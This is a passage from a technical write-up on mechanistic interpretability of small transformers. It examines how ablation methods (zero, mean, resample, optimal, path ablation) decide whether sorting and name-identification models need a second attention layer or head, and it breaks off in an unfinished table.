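Two-layer models with the same kind of lists and the same scale of 0.01 left their second layer unused in 74 of 100 seeds. If each of the three later layers in a four-layer model stayed unused with that probability, independently of the others, 41 percent of the models (0.74³), or about 20 of the 50, would need only one layer, but none did. The training schedules also differed, so depth may not be the only cause. But the result fits poorly with the idea that models use additional layers when the task is hard for their capacity, because four-layer models have more capacity and use more of it.

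*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In transformers of different depths trained on the same data, the similarity between layers changed in much the same way, but over more layers in the deeper models. The paper concludes that transformers tend to "stretch" a computation over all the available layers. Sorting models do this only partly, since in some seeds the last one or two layers are unnecessary.

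Unequal initial scales also have a weaker effect in four-layer models than in two-layer models. With two layers, giving the first layer a 20 percent larger scale made every seed single-stage. With four layers, giving the first layer twice the scale of the others did so in 14 of 50 seeds (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 42 percent). None of the same 50 seeds was single-stage with equal scales, so this is still good evidence that the scales matter.

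The whole model is also given a single class, though its need for a layer may vary with the input. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined this with questions about family relationships. The models with the clearest signs of adaptive depth reached plausible predictions in earlier layers when the question was easier. A sorting model may likewise need its fourth layer only for unusual gaps. Under the 0.999 rule, it would belong in the four-layer class if it sorted more than one list in a thousand incorrectly without that layer.

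### Two heads in one layer

When a layer has several heads, they all work on the same stream, and the layer adds up their results. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two heads in a one-layer model, the readout receives

e + h₁ + h₂ + m₁, where m₁ = MLP₁(e + h₁ + h₂)

Neither head receives anything from the other. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 such models on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 256. The embeddings had length 128, so each head had vectors of length 64, which is enough for one head to sort on its own.

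They then zeroed one head before the output projection. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "head 1" in one seed does not correspond to "head 1" in another. For each model, they therefore chose the head whose removal reduced accuracy the least. If a model fails even without that head, it needs all its heads. They counted how many models kept at least 95 percent of their sequence accuracy.

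All 20 models lost most of their accuracy, whichever head was removed. If as many as one in seven such models had a removable head, the probability of finding none among 20 would be only about 5 percent.

Models with two layers, two heads per layer and embeddings of length 48 behaved the same way. Five seeds produced single-stage models, which could lose any head of the second layer. The other seeds produced models that needed every head in both layers. Gatmiry and colleagues found this pattern with up to three heads per layer, but with four or eight, removable heads became more common even in second layers that the model needed. Selecting the head whose removal hurts performance least may account for part of that increase. If every head had an independent 10 percent chance of being removable, a layer with two heads would contain at least one removable head 19 percent of the time, and a layer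 with eight heads 57 percent of the time.

The amount of training can matter too. Michel and colleagues removed heads throughout the training of a small German-to-English translation model with eight heads per layer. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40 percent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of the original score.

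### Why a model might need both heads

Urdshals and Urdshals offer a possible explanation from their one-layer models without an MLP. In the standard two-head version, the heads divide the numbers from 0 to 50 into regions, and each head handles the current numbers' successors in its own regions. Removing either head should make such a model fail, because the remaining head covers only part of the number range.

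They also found models in which one head was practically switched off, with weights orders of magnitude smaller than the other's. The outcome depended on how much the gaps in the training lists varied. With a mean gap of about 5, they found:

| Variance of the gaps | What the two heads do |
|---|---|
| up to 6.8 | One head sorts, the other is practically off |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head sorts, the other makes small corrections |
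| 10.8 and above | The heads divide the number range |

For K numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the variance of the gaps is

K(N + 1)(N − K) / ((K + 1)²(K + 2))

With K = 16 and N = 256, the variance is about 190 and the mean gap is 15.1. The closest model in Urdshals and Urdshals had a mean gap of 18.3 and a variance of 266, and its heads divided the range. The result for all 20 models may therefore reflect the random lists rather than a general tendency of two-head layers. Training the same models on lists with nearly even gaps and then removing a head would test this.

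*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a related case outside sorting, in which a marker indicated whether the model should retrieve the token one or three places back. One head could do this without error. Models with two heads were just as accurate, but retrieval from three places back could no longer be traced to either head alone.

### Removing a head and removing a layer

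The 20 one-layer models fail after losing a head, just as a two-stage model does, yet they have no second attention layer. A loss of accuracy after the removal of one head is therefore no evidence of a second stage. Both heads may sit in the same layer and add their results to the stream side by side. In a model with two layers and two heads in each, the possible removals compare as follows:

| Removed | Attention that remains | What a failure means |
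|---|---|---|
| Both heads of layer 2 | Both heads of layer 1 | The model needs the second attention layer |
| One head of layer 2 | Three heads | The model needs that head |
| One head of layer 1 | Three heads | The model needs that head |

Success is also ambiguous, because a model that still solves the task after losing any single second-layer head may need the layer. The remaining heads may be able to do the job. Classifying a model as single-stage therefore requires removing all the second-layer heads at once. This matters most in layers with four or eight heads, where single heads are more often dispensable.

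Little is known about how sorting works in the four-layer models that need three or four attention layers. Gatmiry and colleagues examined them briefly and found no clear division of labour by gap size, and the number of candidates that receive attention did not shrink from layer to layer.

### Which models can sort longer lists

Four-layer models that need only the first attention layer fail on lists much longer than 16 numbers, while all those that need two or more layers succeed. As in two-layer models, the label predicts which models can sort these longer lists.

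Two-layer models with two heads per layer sorted long lists at every width and initialization scale that Gatmiry and colleagues tried, whether the models were single-stage or two-stage. In one setting they chose, with embeddings of length 64, all of these models were single-stage and still sorted long lists. One-layer models with two heads also succeeded, while those with one head failed.

In these comparisons, the models that fail are the ones that sort with a single head. The number of heads in use may be a better predictor of generalization than the number of stages, at least for models trained on 16 numbers or more. It is imperfect, because a few two-layer models with a larger second layer at initialization also generalized less well.

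A second head in the same layer could help with narrow gaps by letting each head cover a smaller region. Urdshals and Urdshals argue that this lets a head separate close numbers more sharply. Suppose a head's attention scores can span 50 points. Over a region of 250 numbers, the score falls by 0.2 per unit, and the nearer of two consecutive integers gets 1.2 times the weight of the other. Over a region of 50 numbers, the score can fall by 1 per unit, and the ratio rises to 2.7.

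One observation by Gatmiry and colleagues counts against this explanation. When the heads of their standard model divided up the range during training, the loss fell on lists like those in training but not on lists with a mean gap of only 2.2. They report no analysis of how the heads in their two-head models divide the work, so it is still unknown why those models succeed.

Adding heads does not always help with long inputs. In the retrieval experiments of *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, splitting the same width among four heads instead of one reduced the highest attention weight on 48-token inputs from 0.69 to 0.30. Unlike the sorting models, those models use a positional encoding, and each smaller head receives a smaller share of it.

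### How far the cutoffs could move

The 0.999 rule, the 95 percent rule and the cutoff of 90 percent token accuracy from one count of two-layer models can label the same model differently. For a model that sorted 16-number lists perfectly before the removal, they compare like this:

| Sequence accuracy after removal | 0.999 rule | 95% rule | 90% token rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | removable | removable | removable |
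| 0.97 | needed | removable | removable |
| 0.92 | needed | needed | removable |
| 0.50 | needed | needed | either |
| 0 | needed | needed | either |

"Either" means that the result depends on how many predictions are wrong in the failed lists.

The cutoff makes little difference for the one-layer models with two heads. All 20 lost most of their accuracy when a head was removed, so none would have counted as having a removable head even with a cutoff of 50 percent.

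For a four-layer model, the class changes only when the cutoff passes one of the accuracies measured in the three steps. In the earlier example, these were 1.000, 0.9996 and 0.41. Any cutoff above 0.41 and up to 0.9996 puts the model in the two-layer class. A cutoff of 0.9999 would put it in the three-layer class, and 0.4 would make it single-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues do not say how far they moved the cutoff, but they write that the number of removable layers is "very robust" to it, which implies that few of their models have accuracies close to the cutoff.

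A cutoff stricter than 0.999 would need far more test lists to give stable labels. Even at 0.999, a model with a true failure rate of one list in a thousand after a removal will fail on five of 5,000 lists on average, and it will pass only about 62 percent of the time.

Lowering the cutoff tests the classes less than it appears to, because a small share of wrong predictions is enough to put an error in most lists. If errors are independent, a model that still gets nine out of ten predictions right without its fourth attention layer would be in the four-layer class under any cutoff above 0.19. The classes can therefore stay the same as the cutoff is lowered, even if removing some of the needed layers changes only a small share of the predictions.

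## Two heads in parallel and two heads in series

The one-layer sorting models with two heads show that a model can need two heads even when neither receives anything from the other. In a two-layer model, the second head may also depend on the first head's result. Parallel and serial solutions are easier to compare on a much simpler task than sorting.

### A task with sixty inputs

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers on lists of three names in which one name occurs twice. The model has to predict the name that occurs once. After "John, Mary, Mary" the answer is John, and after "John, Mary, John" it is Mary. A start marker precedes the names, and the model makes its prediction at a second marker after them. This is a symbolic version of a task that *Interpretability in the Wild*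 studied in GPT-2 small, where the model continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

With six names, there are 6 · 5 = 30 ways to choose the first two and two ways to choose the third, which makes 60 inputs. Every training step used all 60, so a perfect score means that the model gets these inputs right, but no inputs are left to test whether it has learned a general rule.

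The models have only attention layers, with no MLPs or normalization, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the heads' outputs. Unlike in the sorting models, the embedding e includes information about position. The residual stream has eight dimensions, one for each of the six names and two markers. A head that is alone in its layer has query, key and value vectors of length 8, while two heads in the same layer each have vectors of length 4. The two one-layer models therefore have the same number of weights, and the two-layer model has twice as many attention weights.

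| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer, one head | Fails, with a probability of about 50% for each of the two names in the input |
| One layer, two heads | Gets all 60 inputs right |
| Two layers, one head each | Also solves the task |

The single head gives the two names about equal attention and raises the score of every name it attends to. This rules out the four absent names but leaves the other two tied. Adhikari takes the failure to mean that one head cannot both find the right name and copy it, but the evidence comes from trained models, and other weights might still work. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* proves a limit for a different small task, the Endpoint Selection Problem, which involves the arcs of a directed graph. If the graph contains a cycle, a one-layer attention-only transformer with one head cannot solve the problem, however long its vectors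 are.

### Two outputs that add up

To find out how the one-layer model with two heads solves the task, Adhikari compared each head's output at the last position with the embeddings of the two names. The first head's output is closest to the sum of the two embeddings, so it supports both names. The second head's output is closest to the correct name's embedding minus the repeated name's, so it supports the correct name and counts against the repeated one. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

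| | Correct name | Repeated name | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second head | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The real division is less clean, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

Removing the second head from this example would leave the two names tied at 3. Removing the first would give scores of 2, −2 and 0, and the correct name would still win. But if the second head only lowered the repeated name's score, removing the first head would leave the correct name tied at 0 with the four absent names. Two heads that add their outputs can therefore both be necessary, depending on what each adds to the scores. Adhikari does not report accuracy for any of the models with a whole head removed.

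How the second head produces its contrast is also less obvious than it looks. On average, it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. In a one-layer model, however, a name's attention score depends only on the name, its position and the marker at which the model makes its prediction. If John comes first and Mary second, the ratio between their attention weights is the same whether the third name is John or Mary, because the third name can change only the softmax denominator, which both weights share.

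That is enough to produce the average pattern. Suppose that, before this division, John always counts 4 and Mary always counts 1, whatever their position:

| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Mary, John, John | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| John, Mary, John | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Mary, John, Mary | 17% | 67% | 17% |

In the first two rows, the first name is the correct answer and gets 39 percent of the weight on average, while the second name gets 31 percent. In the last two rows, the second name is correct and the averages are reversed. An averaged attention map would therefore suggest that the head looks for the name that occurs once, although it always gives John four times as much weight as Mary in the first two positions.

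A head in a second layer does not have this limitation. The first layer may already have added information about which name recurs, and the second-layer head can then attend based on that information.

### How a two-layer model can imitate the parallel solution

The second layer's head receives e + a₁, but its query, key and value matrices can ignore the directions in which a₁ lies. Adhikari points out that the model is then equivalent to the one-layer model with two heads, with each head writing to its own four dimensions of the stream. The readout receives e + a₁ + a₂ in either case. The difference lies in how a₂ comes about:

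- in parallel: a₂ = Attention₂(e)
- in series: a₂ = Attention₂(e + a₁)

Removing the second head leaves e + a₁ at the readout whether the heads are in parallel or in series, so it cannot distinguish the two arrangements. Removing the first head does not reliably distinguish them either, because accuracy can collapse in both, though for different reasons. In the parallel case, the readout still receives e + a₂, with a₂ unchanged. In the serial case, it receives e + a₂′, where a₂′ is what the second head computes without the first head's output.

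### Cutting the link between the heads

To separate the two cases, one can leave a₁ in the stream for the readout and take it out of the second head's input only. This is a path ablation, which removes a component's effect along one route and leaves its other routes open. An earlier head can influence a later one in three ways, which researchers call composition:

- Query composition: a₁ at the current position affects what the second head looks for.
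- Key composition: a₁ at another position affects how well that position matches the query.
- Value composition: a₁ at another position becomes part of the information that the second head brings back.

The first two change where the second head attends, and the third changes what it moves.

Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from one of these inputs at a time. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages, assuming the intact model gets all 60 inputs right.

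| Where a₁ is missing | Drop in accuracy | Inputs still right |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | 0 of 60 |
| Values | about 93.33% | 4 of 60 |
| Keys | about 26.67% | 44 of 60 |

If the heads worked only in parallel, none of the three cuts would have any effect. This model's second head therefore depends on the first.

The result for queries makes sense because the model always predicts at the same marker in the same position. The embedding there is identical for all 60 inputs, so without a₁ the second head's query is identical too. Only the first head can make that query depend on the names in the list.

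The result for values is consistent with the first head's attention from the third name, which shifts between the first two names depending on which one recurs. The first head can thus collect at that position information about the match, and the second head can move it to the last position. Adhikari likewise describes the second head as attending to information that the first layer has gathered.

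The three drops add up to 220 percent, so they are not shares of a total, and many predictions evidently need a₁ in more than one place. The two larger drops are also bigger than lost information alone would explain. A model that picked one of the six names at random would get about 10 inputs right, and one that guessed between the two names in the list would get about 30. A model that gets none right makes systematic errors, so the second head's altered output probably pushes it towards wrong answers. The cuts show that the model depends on each route, but the sizes of the drops do not measure how much information each route normally carries.

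Adhikari suggests that training finds a solution with composition more easily than one that keeps the heads' outputs in separate dimensions. This goes beyond the evidence, because Adhikari gives results of these cuts for only one two-layer model and reports no comparison across seeds. Small changes in the initial weights were enough to change the sorting models' solution, so another seed of the name model might solve the task in parallel.

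### When the task requires heads in series

In some tasks there is no parallel alternative. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a retrieval task in which each answer leads to the next, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" With D retrieval steps, a transformer needs at least

log₃(2D)

layers. The proof assumes that one position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. Under these assumptions, the number of tokens whose information a position holds can at most triple with each layer.

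For D = 3 the formula gives 1.6, so the minimum is two layers. Muşat trained three transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer on this case, requiring them to output the intermediate results as well. In experiments without that requirement, the models never learned the task. Each of the three models used only four of its 12 heads, although three would have been enough, and Muşat confirmed the circuits with ablations. In all three, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, but the circuits were otherwise very different. So even when a task forces heads to work in series, studying one trained model doesn't reliably show how another will solve it.

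### Composition in two-layer language models

Elhage and colleagues distinguished the three kinds of composition in their study of attention-only language models with up to two layers. They observed that a two-layer model without composition is just a one-layer model with extra heads. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, most heads took no substantial part in composition. The main exception was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which they called induction heads.

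An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the tokens K and R next to each other, and K later occurs again:

1. At every position, the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. At R, the stream therefore contains the information that K came just before.
2. At the second K, the induction head forms a query that matches positions preceded by a K.
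3. The key at R contains the information from step 1, so it matches, and the head attends to R.
4. The head copies R, which raises R's score as the next token.

This also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The first head contributes by changing where the induction head attends. Its output doesn't have to reach the readout directly, as long as it reaches the induction head.

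Elhage and colleagues identified the link from the model's weights. For key composition they computed

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV is the product of the first head's output and value matrices, and W_QK combines the second head's query and key matrices. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio is zero if nothing the first head can write affects the second head's keys. Random matrices give a ratio above zero, so the value expected by chance was subtracted.

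A programming error affected the first published diagram of these ratios. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, but it also shows that two induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to several recent tokens. Each ratio measures how strongly the weights connect two heads, but finding out whether the model's predictions depend on that connection requires intervening in the model as it runs.

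### Removing paths by their length

Elhage and colleagues made such an intervention for value composition. They sorted the paths from the embedding to the readout by the number of heads along the way. A path of order zero goes straight to the readout, a path of order one passes through a single head, and a path of order two passes through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. They removed the longer paths by running the model several times:

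1. Run the model normally and record all attention weights.
2. Run it again with the recorded attention weights. Store each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the readout. Measure the loss.
3. Run it again with the same attention weights, and add the outputs stored in step 2. The heads computed these from bare embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and all paths through one head. Store the new outputs.
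4. Run it once more and add the outputs stored in step 3, which also contain the paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of each order. The method works because, with fixed attention weights and without normalization, a head's output is a linear function of its input. With one head in each layer, the second head's output therefore splits into two terms:

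a₂ = A₂(e) + A₂(a₁)

A₂ is the second head with its attention weights fixed. The first term is a path of order one, and the second term is a path of order two.

Elhage and colleagues found that paths of order two had only a small effect on the loss in the model they tested. They recommended concentrating on the direct path and on paths through single heads, especially heads in the second layer.

Second-layer heads may still need the first layer even when the procedure counts their effect as a path of order one. In step 2, the induction head at the second K works on bare embeddings, without the first head's output. It still attends to R because the attention weights come from the intact model, where the first head had made R's key match. Step 3 adds the resulting output to the stream, and the procedure counts the improvement as a path of order one through the induction head, although that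 head could not have found R alone. Freezing the attention weights hides how much the model needs the first head, because it preserves everything that head does through queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their result rules out only value composition as important, and they mention that variants of the procedure could isolate query and key composition.

In Adhikari's two-layer model, the same procedure would detect the dependence through values but miss the dependence through queries, even though cutting the query route alone makes every prediction wrong. It would also be a poor test of the two-stage sorting models, because the first head's hint about the next number reaches the second head through its query.

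One can study effects on attention directly by measuring how an earlier head changes a later head's attention scores. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) did this for GPT-2 on the name task in ordinary sentences and drew a graph with a link for each direct effect. The links generally belonged to paths that affect GPT-2's ability to do the task. Newer methods can still miss effects on attention, as freezing attention weights does. According to a 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, one type of attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a language model influence each other, leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns.

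### Applying the tests to a two-layer model

In a model with MLPs, cutting the link takes more care, because the first head's output also reaches the second head through the first MLP. In the sorting models this is the main route. To cut it too, one would have to run the first MLP without a₁ and give the second head e + MLP₁(e) instead of e + a₁ + m₁. The second MLP and the readout would still receive the original a₁ and m₁. It also makes sense to cut the link for queries, keys and values together before testing each separately, since a model might still solve the task through one of them when only another is cut.

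A model can also combine both arrangements, as the two-stage sorting models seem to do at different gap sizes. Cutting the link should then do damage on some inputs and not on others. For the two pure cases, the tests compare as follows:

| Test | Heads in parallel | Heads in series |
|---|---|---|
| Remove head 1 | Accuracy falls if the readout needs a₁ | Accuracy falls because head 2 lacks the input it needs |
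| Remove head 2 | Accuracy falls if the readout needs a₂ | Accuracy falls because the readout needs a₂ |
| Cut the link, but keep a₁ for the readout | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

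## What is put in place of the removed head

The tests so far remove the second head by setting a₂ to zero. The sum at the readout still includes a₂, so removing the head always means replacing a₂ with some vector, and zero is only one option. Different replacements can give the same model different labels.

### A constant part and a varying part

Take the average of a head's output over many inputs and call it μ. On a particular input x, the output is then

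a₂(x) = μ + d(x)

where d(x) is the difference between this output and the average. The vector μ is the same for every list, so it contains no information about the list at hand. Only d(x) can pass on what the head has collected from other positions. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation puts μ in place of a₂(x) and so removes only d(x).

A head's output can easily contain a constant part, because many transformers add a fixed bias vector b to every value vector. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of the vectors v + b is the weighted average of the v, plus b. The head therefore adds the same b at every position, wherever it attends. Some models add a second bias after the output projection. Zeroing a head before the projection leaves that bias in the residual stream, while skipping the whole attention module removes it, so these two forms of zero ablation can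 differ.

### A head that always does the same thing

Here is an invented case. A sorting model's second head always subtracts 4 from the separator's logit (its score at the readout) and does nothing else. Suppose the rest of the model gives the correct next number a score of 6 and the separator a score of 8:

| Second head | Correct number | Separator | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | Correct number |
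| Zero ablation | 6 | 8 | Separator |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | Correct number |

Setting the head's output to zero makes the model output the separator every time, so sequence accuracy falls to 0 and the model counts as two-stage. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which changes nothing here because the output is constant. Accuracy therefore stays at 100 percent, and the same model counts as single-stage.

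Zero ablation correctly shows that this model cannot sort without the vector its second head adds. But that vector carries no information from other positions, so one could add it to the output bias of the second MLP and remove the head permanently. If a stage is a round of collecting information from other positions, the model has only one stage, and mean ablation gives the better label.

### Replacements that mislead the rest of the model

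Mean ablation also has a weakness, because the average of many normal outputs may not be a normal output. If a second head usually adds a vector for the next number, the mean μ blends the vectors for many numbers. Later components might respond as they would to a number around 130, even when the current number is 250.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the removal of the information that the head supplied. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Under deletion, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Under spoofing, it receives the component's value for the other input, so it is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

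Resample ablation deliberately uses such a value, replacing the head's output with its output on another input drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation chooses the other input so that it differs only in what matters for the task. For a sorting model, one could change the 7 in the list 2, 5, 7, 9 to an 8, then run the model on the original list with the second head's output at the 5 replaced by its output there on the changed list. If the model now predicts 8, which is not in the original list, the head's output identifies the next number.

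Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant vector that does the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimizes the average loss when a replaces a₂(x)

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the intact model. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting the vector by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. This includes random replacements, as in resample ablation, because their average loss is the average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses.

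| Replacement | What takes the place of a₂(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Does the model work if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | μ | Does it work if the head always adds its average output? |
| Resample | The output from another input | Does it work with a normal output that belongs to a different list? |
| Optimal | a* | Does it work with any fixed vector at all? |

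Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if later components respond linearly to the head's output and the loss is a squared distance. Neither condition holds in a sorting model with an MLP after the head. The mean may still be close to the best constant in such a model, but one has to check whether it is.

Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant in optimal ablation may distort what later components compute, since there may be no neutral value. The constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model never used for the task. They consider this unlikely in complex tasks because idle mechanisms waste capacity. But sorting is a simple task, and some two-layer models leave a whole attention layer idle.

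### Averaging over positions

Mean ablation also requires choosing which outputs to average. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position in the text, except the last positions, which they pool. Very few of their prompts reach those positions, so a separate mean at each one could identify the prompt.

Separate means would cause a different problem in sorting. For 16 numbers from 1 to 256, the i-th smallest is on average

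i · 257 / 17

so the eighth is about 121. A mean for the position where the model has to predict the eighth number would probably reflect numbers around 121. It would thus give the model a rough idea of the answer, and of its place in the output, which a model without positional encodings does not otherwise receive. One mean over all the positions that follow the separator avoids this. The separator itself needs its own mean, since the model does a different job there, finding the minimum.

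### When a missing vector changes the scale

Because of normalization, replacing a head's constant output with zero also changes the scale of the rest of the stream. Li and Janson write normalization as division by the vector's length (the common version first subtracts the average of the vector's entries). Suppose the stream without a₂ has length 3, and the second head always adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5, so normalization shrinks the rest of the stream from length 3 to 0.6. With the head's output set to zero, that same part has length 1 after normalization, and the second MLP receives it 1.67 times as large. A neuron that activates only above 0.8 would be inactive in the intact model and active after the removal, although no information is missing.

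The readout is less sensitive to scale. If it has no bias, rescaling its input multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so a change of scale alone can alter the prediction only through the second MLP.

Mean ablation avoids the change of scale when the head's output is constant, but not when it varies a lot. The average squared length of the outputs is the squared length of the mean output μ plus the average squared length of the deviation from it, d(x). If μ has length 1 and d(x) always has length 4, a typical output has a length of about 4.1, and mean ablation replaces it with a vector of length 1. The change of scale is then nearly as large as with zero ablation. Resample ablation keeps the typical length. Zeroing the head but reusing the normalization factors from the intact run would show how much of the damage comes from the change of scale.

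### A middle layer that hardly needs its input

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, applied mean ablation to a small trained model. Each input was a sequence of vectors with 40 entries that followed the rule

next vector = c · current vector + d

with the same number c and the same vector d throughout a sequence. The model had to predict each next vector without being told c or d. It had three layers with eight heads each. Bhargav and Gu count layers from zero, so their "first layer" is the middle one.

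The heads in this layer contributed almost nothing directly to the output. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the heads' outputs with their means over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these outputs do not depend significantly on the input. Most of the heads attended to the second vector in the sequence, which varies between sequences, so a constant output would have to come from the matrices that process this vector. Bhargav and Gu found that one head's combined value and output matrix was sparse and had a low effective rank. They take this as support for the idea that the head adds information in only one direction, like a bias.

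The ablation shows that the model's accuracy hardly depends on how these outputs vary, but they could still vary a great deal in directions that later components ignore. Even an output confined to one direction can be large for some inputs and small for others. Measuring the variance of the outputs would settle this. The two errors also have only one significant digit, so the true increase in error could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of five.

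Bhargav and Gu explain why zero ablation can mislead. If a head always adds 100 to the stream, for example, removing the 100 may ruin the model even though the head ignores its input. They report no zero ablation, so it is unknown whether this model needs the constant or could do without the layer.

### How much the choice matters in language models

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately:

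| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero removes about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation, even though that constant carries no more information about the input than zero does. Li and Janson attribute the difference entirely to spoofing. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier methods when a suitable second input exists.

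Their results are for single components of a model that has many, and most of the losses are small. Zero and mean ablation can give similar results when the removal does severe damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The drop on GSM8K was 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation. On arithmetic the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 percent. These differences are smaller than the variation between random samples of test questions.

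How closely zero ablation and mean ablation agree depends partly on the size of the mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units involved in grammar, which are smaller components than heads. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five language models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The mean activations were close to zero in the five models, so the two replacements were almost the same, but in GPT-2 the means were often not close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) likewise found little difference between replacing weights with zero and replacing them with their overall mean, which was tiny. Measuring μ first therefore helps in deciding how far to trust a result from zero ablation.

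The choice also affected the results on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). A method that removes one head at a time scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

A complete collapse after zero ablation is particularly hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed small groups of heads in two reasoning models. When they removed heads they had identified with trivia questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0 on all four maths and science tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to or above its original results. The smaller model may have lost information needed for every kind of question, but losing a constant vector could have the same effect.

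*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both zero and mean ablation can produce activations unlike those in normal operation, and uses counterfactual ablation for its main analysis. Zero ablation can also make a model look better than it should. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses it to silence all heads outside a chosen group and notes that good results may partly come from removing heads that interfered.

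Zeroing an early head also changes the attention weights of later heads. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) got similar results whether or not it froze those weights. Zeroing the second head of a two-layer model doesn't change any other attention weights, since no attention layer follows.

### Which sorting labels could change

Gatmiry and colleagues either zero the second attention layer's output or skip the layer. They report no mean, resample or optimal ablation, so readers can only infer which labels might change with a different replacement.

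If a model sorts perfectly with a₂ set to zero, it does not need the second head's output to vary with the list. The single-stage label is therefore safe if that is what "single-stage" means. Mean ablation could still damage such a model, but that would only show that the mean is a bad constant for it. The two-stage label is less secure, because a model that fails with a₂ at zero may still sort with a₂ fixed at another vector. The share of models labelled two-stage is thus an upper limit on the share that need the second head's output to vary.

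The redirection results are good evidence that most two-stage labels would still hold if something else replaced the removed head. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the second head to attend to a chosen number, the model usually predicted that number, which could not happen if the head's output were constant. Normally, this head also attends to the correct next number almost every time at average gaps, so its output changes with the answer.

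The accuracy at different gaps is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Without their second head, most two-stage models fail mainly at wider gaps, as we would expect if they had lost information about distant numbers. But a missing constant could also produce this pattern. Suppose the correct number in the invented model scores 9 at narrow gaps and 6 at wide ones. Without the constant −4, the separator would score 8 and beat the correct number only at wide gaps.

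Gatmiry and colleagues ran the redirection on two-layer sorting models with one list length and vocabulary size. They report no such test for the minimum-finding and coin models, the four-layer models, or the one-layer models with two heads. In a four-layer model, zeroing three attention layers at once can remove three constants and change the scale more than zeroing one. Some of those models may need fewer layers than their class suggests. The coin models with middling removability are uncertain, since a better constant might raise their accuracy without making it perfect.

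Repeating the removal test with other replacements would take little compute. The first step would be to record a₂ on a few thousand lists, insert its mean, and measure sequence accuracy again. For models that still fail, the next step would be to train a single replacement vector, with only as many parameters as the stream has dimensions. If a model can sort with some constant in place of a₂, it doesn't need information from its second head. It does need that information if no constant works, but gradient descent may fail to find one that does.

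## Models in which other components take over

A badly chosen replacement value can make a model fail even though it did not need the information from the removed head. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may keep its accuracy after an active head is removed if another component can do the same job.

Suppose two heads both support the correct next number. Head 1 raises its lead over the nearest rival by 5 points, head 2 raises it by 4, and all the other components together lower it by 2. (The numbers are invented.)

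| Removed | Lead of the correct number | Output |
|---|---|---|
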